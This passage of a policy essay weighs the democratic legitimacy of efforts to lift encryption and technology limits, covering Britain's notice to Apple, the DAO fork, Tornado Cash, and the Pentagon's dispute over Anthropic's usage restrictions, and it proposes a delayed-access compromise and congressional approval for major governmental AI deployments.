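People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much authority a majority has over an individual's secrets. But facts can show whether a claim to democratic authority is genuine. It helps to know whether a legislature debated the power openly, whether voters can find out how officials use it, and whether the people it affects have a vote. Britain's notice to Apple does well on the first test because Parliament passed the statute behind it. It does badly on the other two because the government kept the notice secret and the original demand covered customers worldwide, including people who cannot vote in Britain.

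Past attempts to lift limits show how much the public's view of the process can vary.

| Limit | Who tried to lift it | How | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's strongest iCloud encryption in Britain | The Home Office | A secret notice, after which Apple withdrew the feature | Press reports, then official confirmation 21 months later |
| The DAO's code | Ethereum's developers and users | A new version of the ledger | The whole debate |
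| Tornado Cash | The US Treasury | Sanctions, which a court rejected | The order and the ruling |
| Anthropic's two restrictions | The Pentagon | An ultimatum, then exclusion | Press reports during the talks, then court records |

In these cases, people persuaded or pressed those who supplied, ran or used the technology rather than defeating the technology itself. The DAO's users had the most open process, but the self-selected 5 per cent who took part were a poor substitute for an electorate.

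### Errors that nobody can undo

Barr's examples concern crimes police might have prevented. On the morning of a 2015 attack in Garland, Texas, one of the gunmen exchanged about 100 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas, and four years later the FBI still could not read them. Reading them might have exposed the contact, but it would have stopped the attack only if agents had already been watching one of the two and could have acted within hours. Barr also said that access to a Mexican cartel's WhatsApp messages could have saved the lives of hundreds of police officers, but he gave no details that outsiders could check, explaining that agencies avoid specifics so as not to help criminals.

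Independent reviewers with security clearances could examine a random sample of investigations in which agents encountered encryption, and record how many failed because of it and how many succeeded on other evidence. The courts' wiretap reports give the number of encrypted cases but not their outcomes.

Errors on the other side are just as permanent, because a stolen key or a message that has been read can't be taken back. The relevant evidence is how often outsiders have broken into systems built for official access, as they did in Athens, and how many people each breach exposed. Records are sparse because victims may not notice a breach and governments may not disclose it.

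The DAO theft could be reversed only because the code imposed a delay, which suggests a compromise. A system could let officials lift a limit after a public notice and a wait of, say, 30 days, during which a court could stop them. The wait would make this useless in a kidnapping, but it might be acceptable for many locked phones that police hold after the crime is over, like the one in San Bernardino. Police forces could check their own files to see what share of warrants would have lost their value after 30 days. If the share is small, the case for instant access is limited to a few emergencies, which a legislature could consider separately.

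### Whether a company's limit is different

Rozenshtein offers a useful test for people who side with Anthropic. He imagines a new administration in 2029 that wants to use models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the president should be able to drop the company. Anyone who would call xAI's refusal an abuse of private power needs a reason to defend Anthropic's refusal other than agreement with its red lines. One possible reason is that Anthropic's terms restricted the government's power over citizens, while xAI's would deny people a legal protection. The difference is real, but a company would still be deciding which uses fall into each category.

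Company limits also reach less far than statutes, which bind the government whichever model it buys. Lawfare calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but inadequate. Rozenshtein points out that the government can get an unrestricted model from another supplier, and Google's looser terms support this. But a company's refusal does not depend on officials' compliance, so it may matter most when a statute is failing to restrain them.

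An inspector general could find out how much a company's terms achieve by checking whether the Pentagon has used its replacement models for anything that Anthropic's two clauses ruled out. If it has, the clauses did restrain it while they lasted. If it has not after several years, that would support the Pentagon's statement that it never wanted those uses.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch should need Congress's approval before it uses advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress would decide before officials came to depend on a system, and no company would have to act as the last safeguard. A president whose party controlled both chambers might win such a vote easily, but the party's members would have to vote in public.
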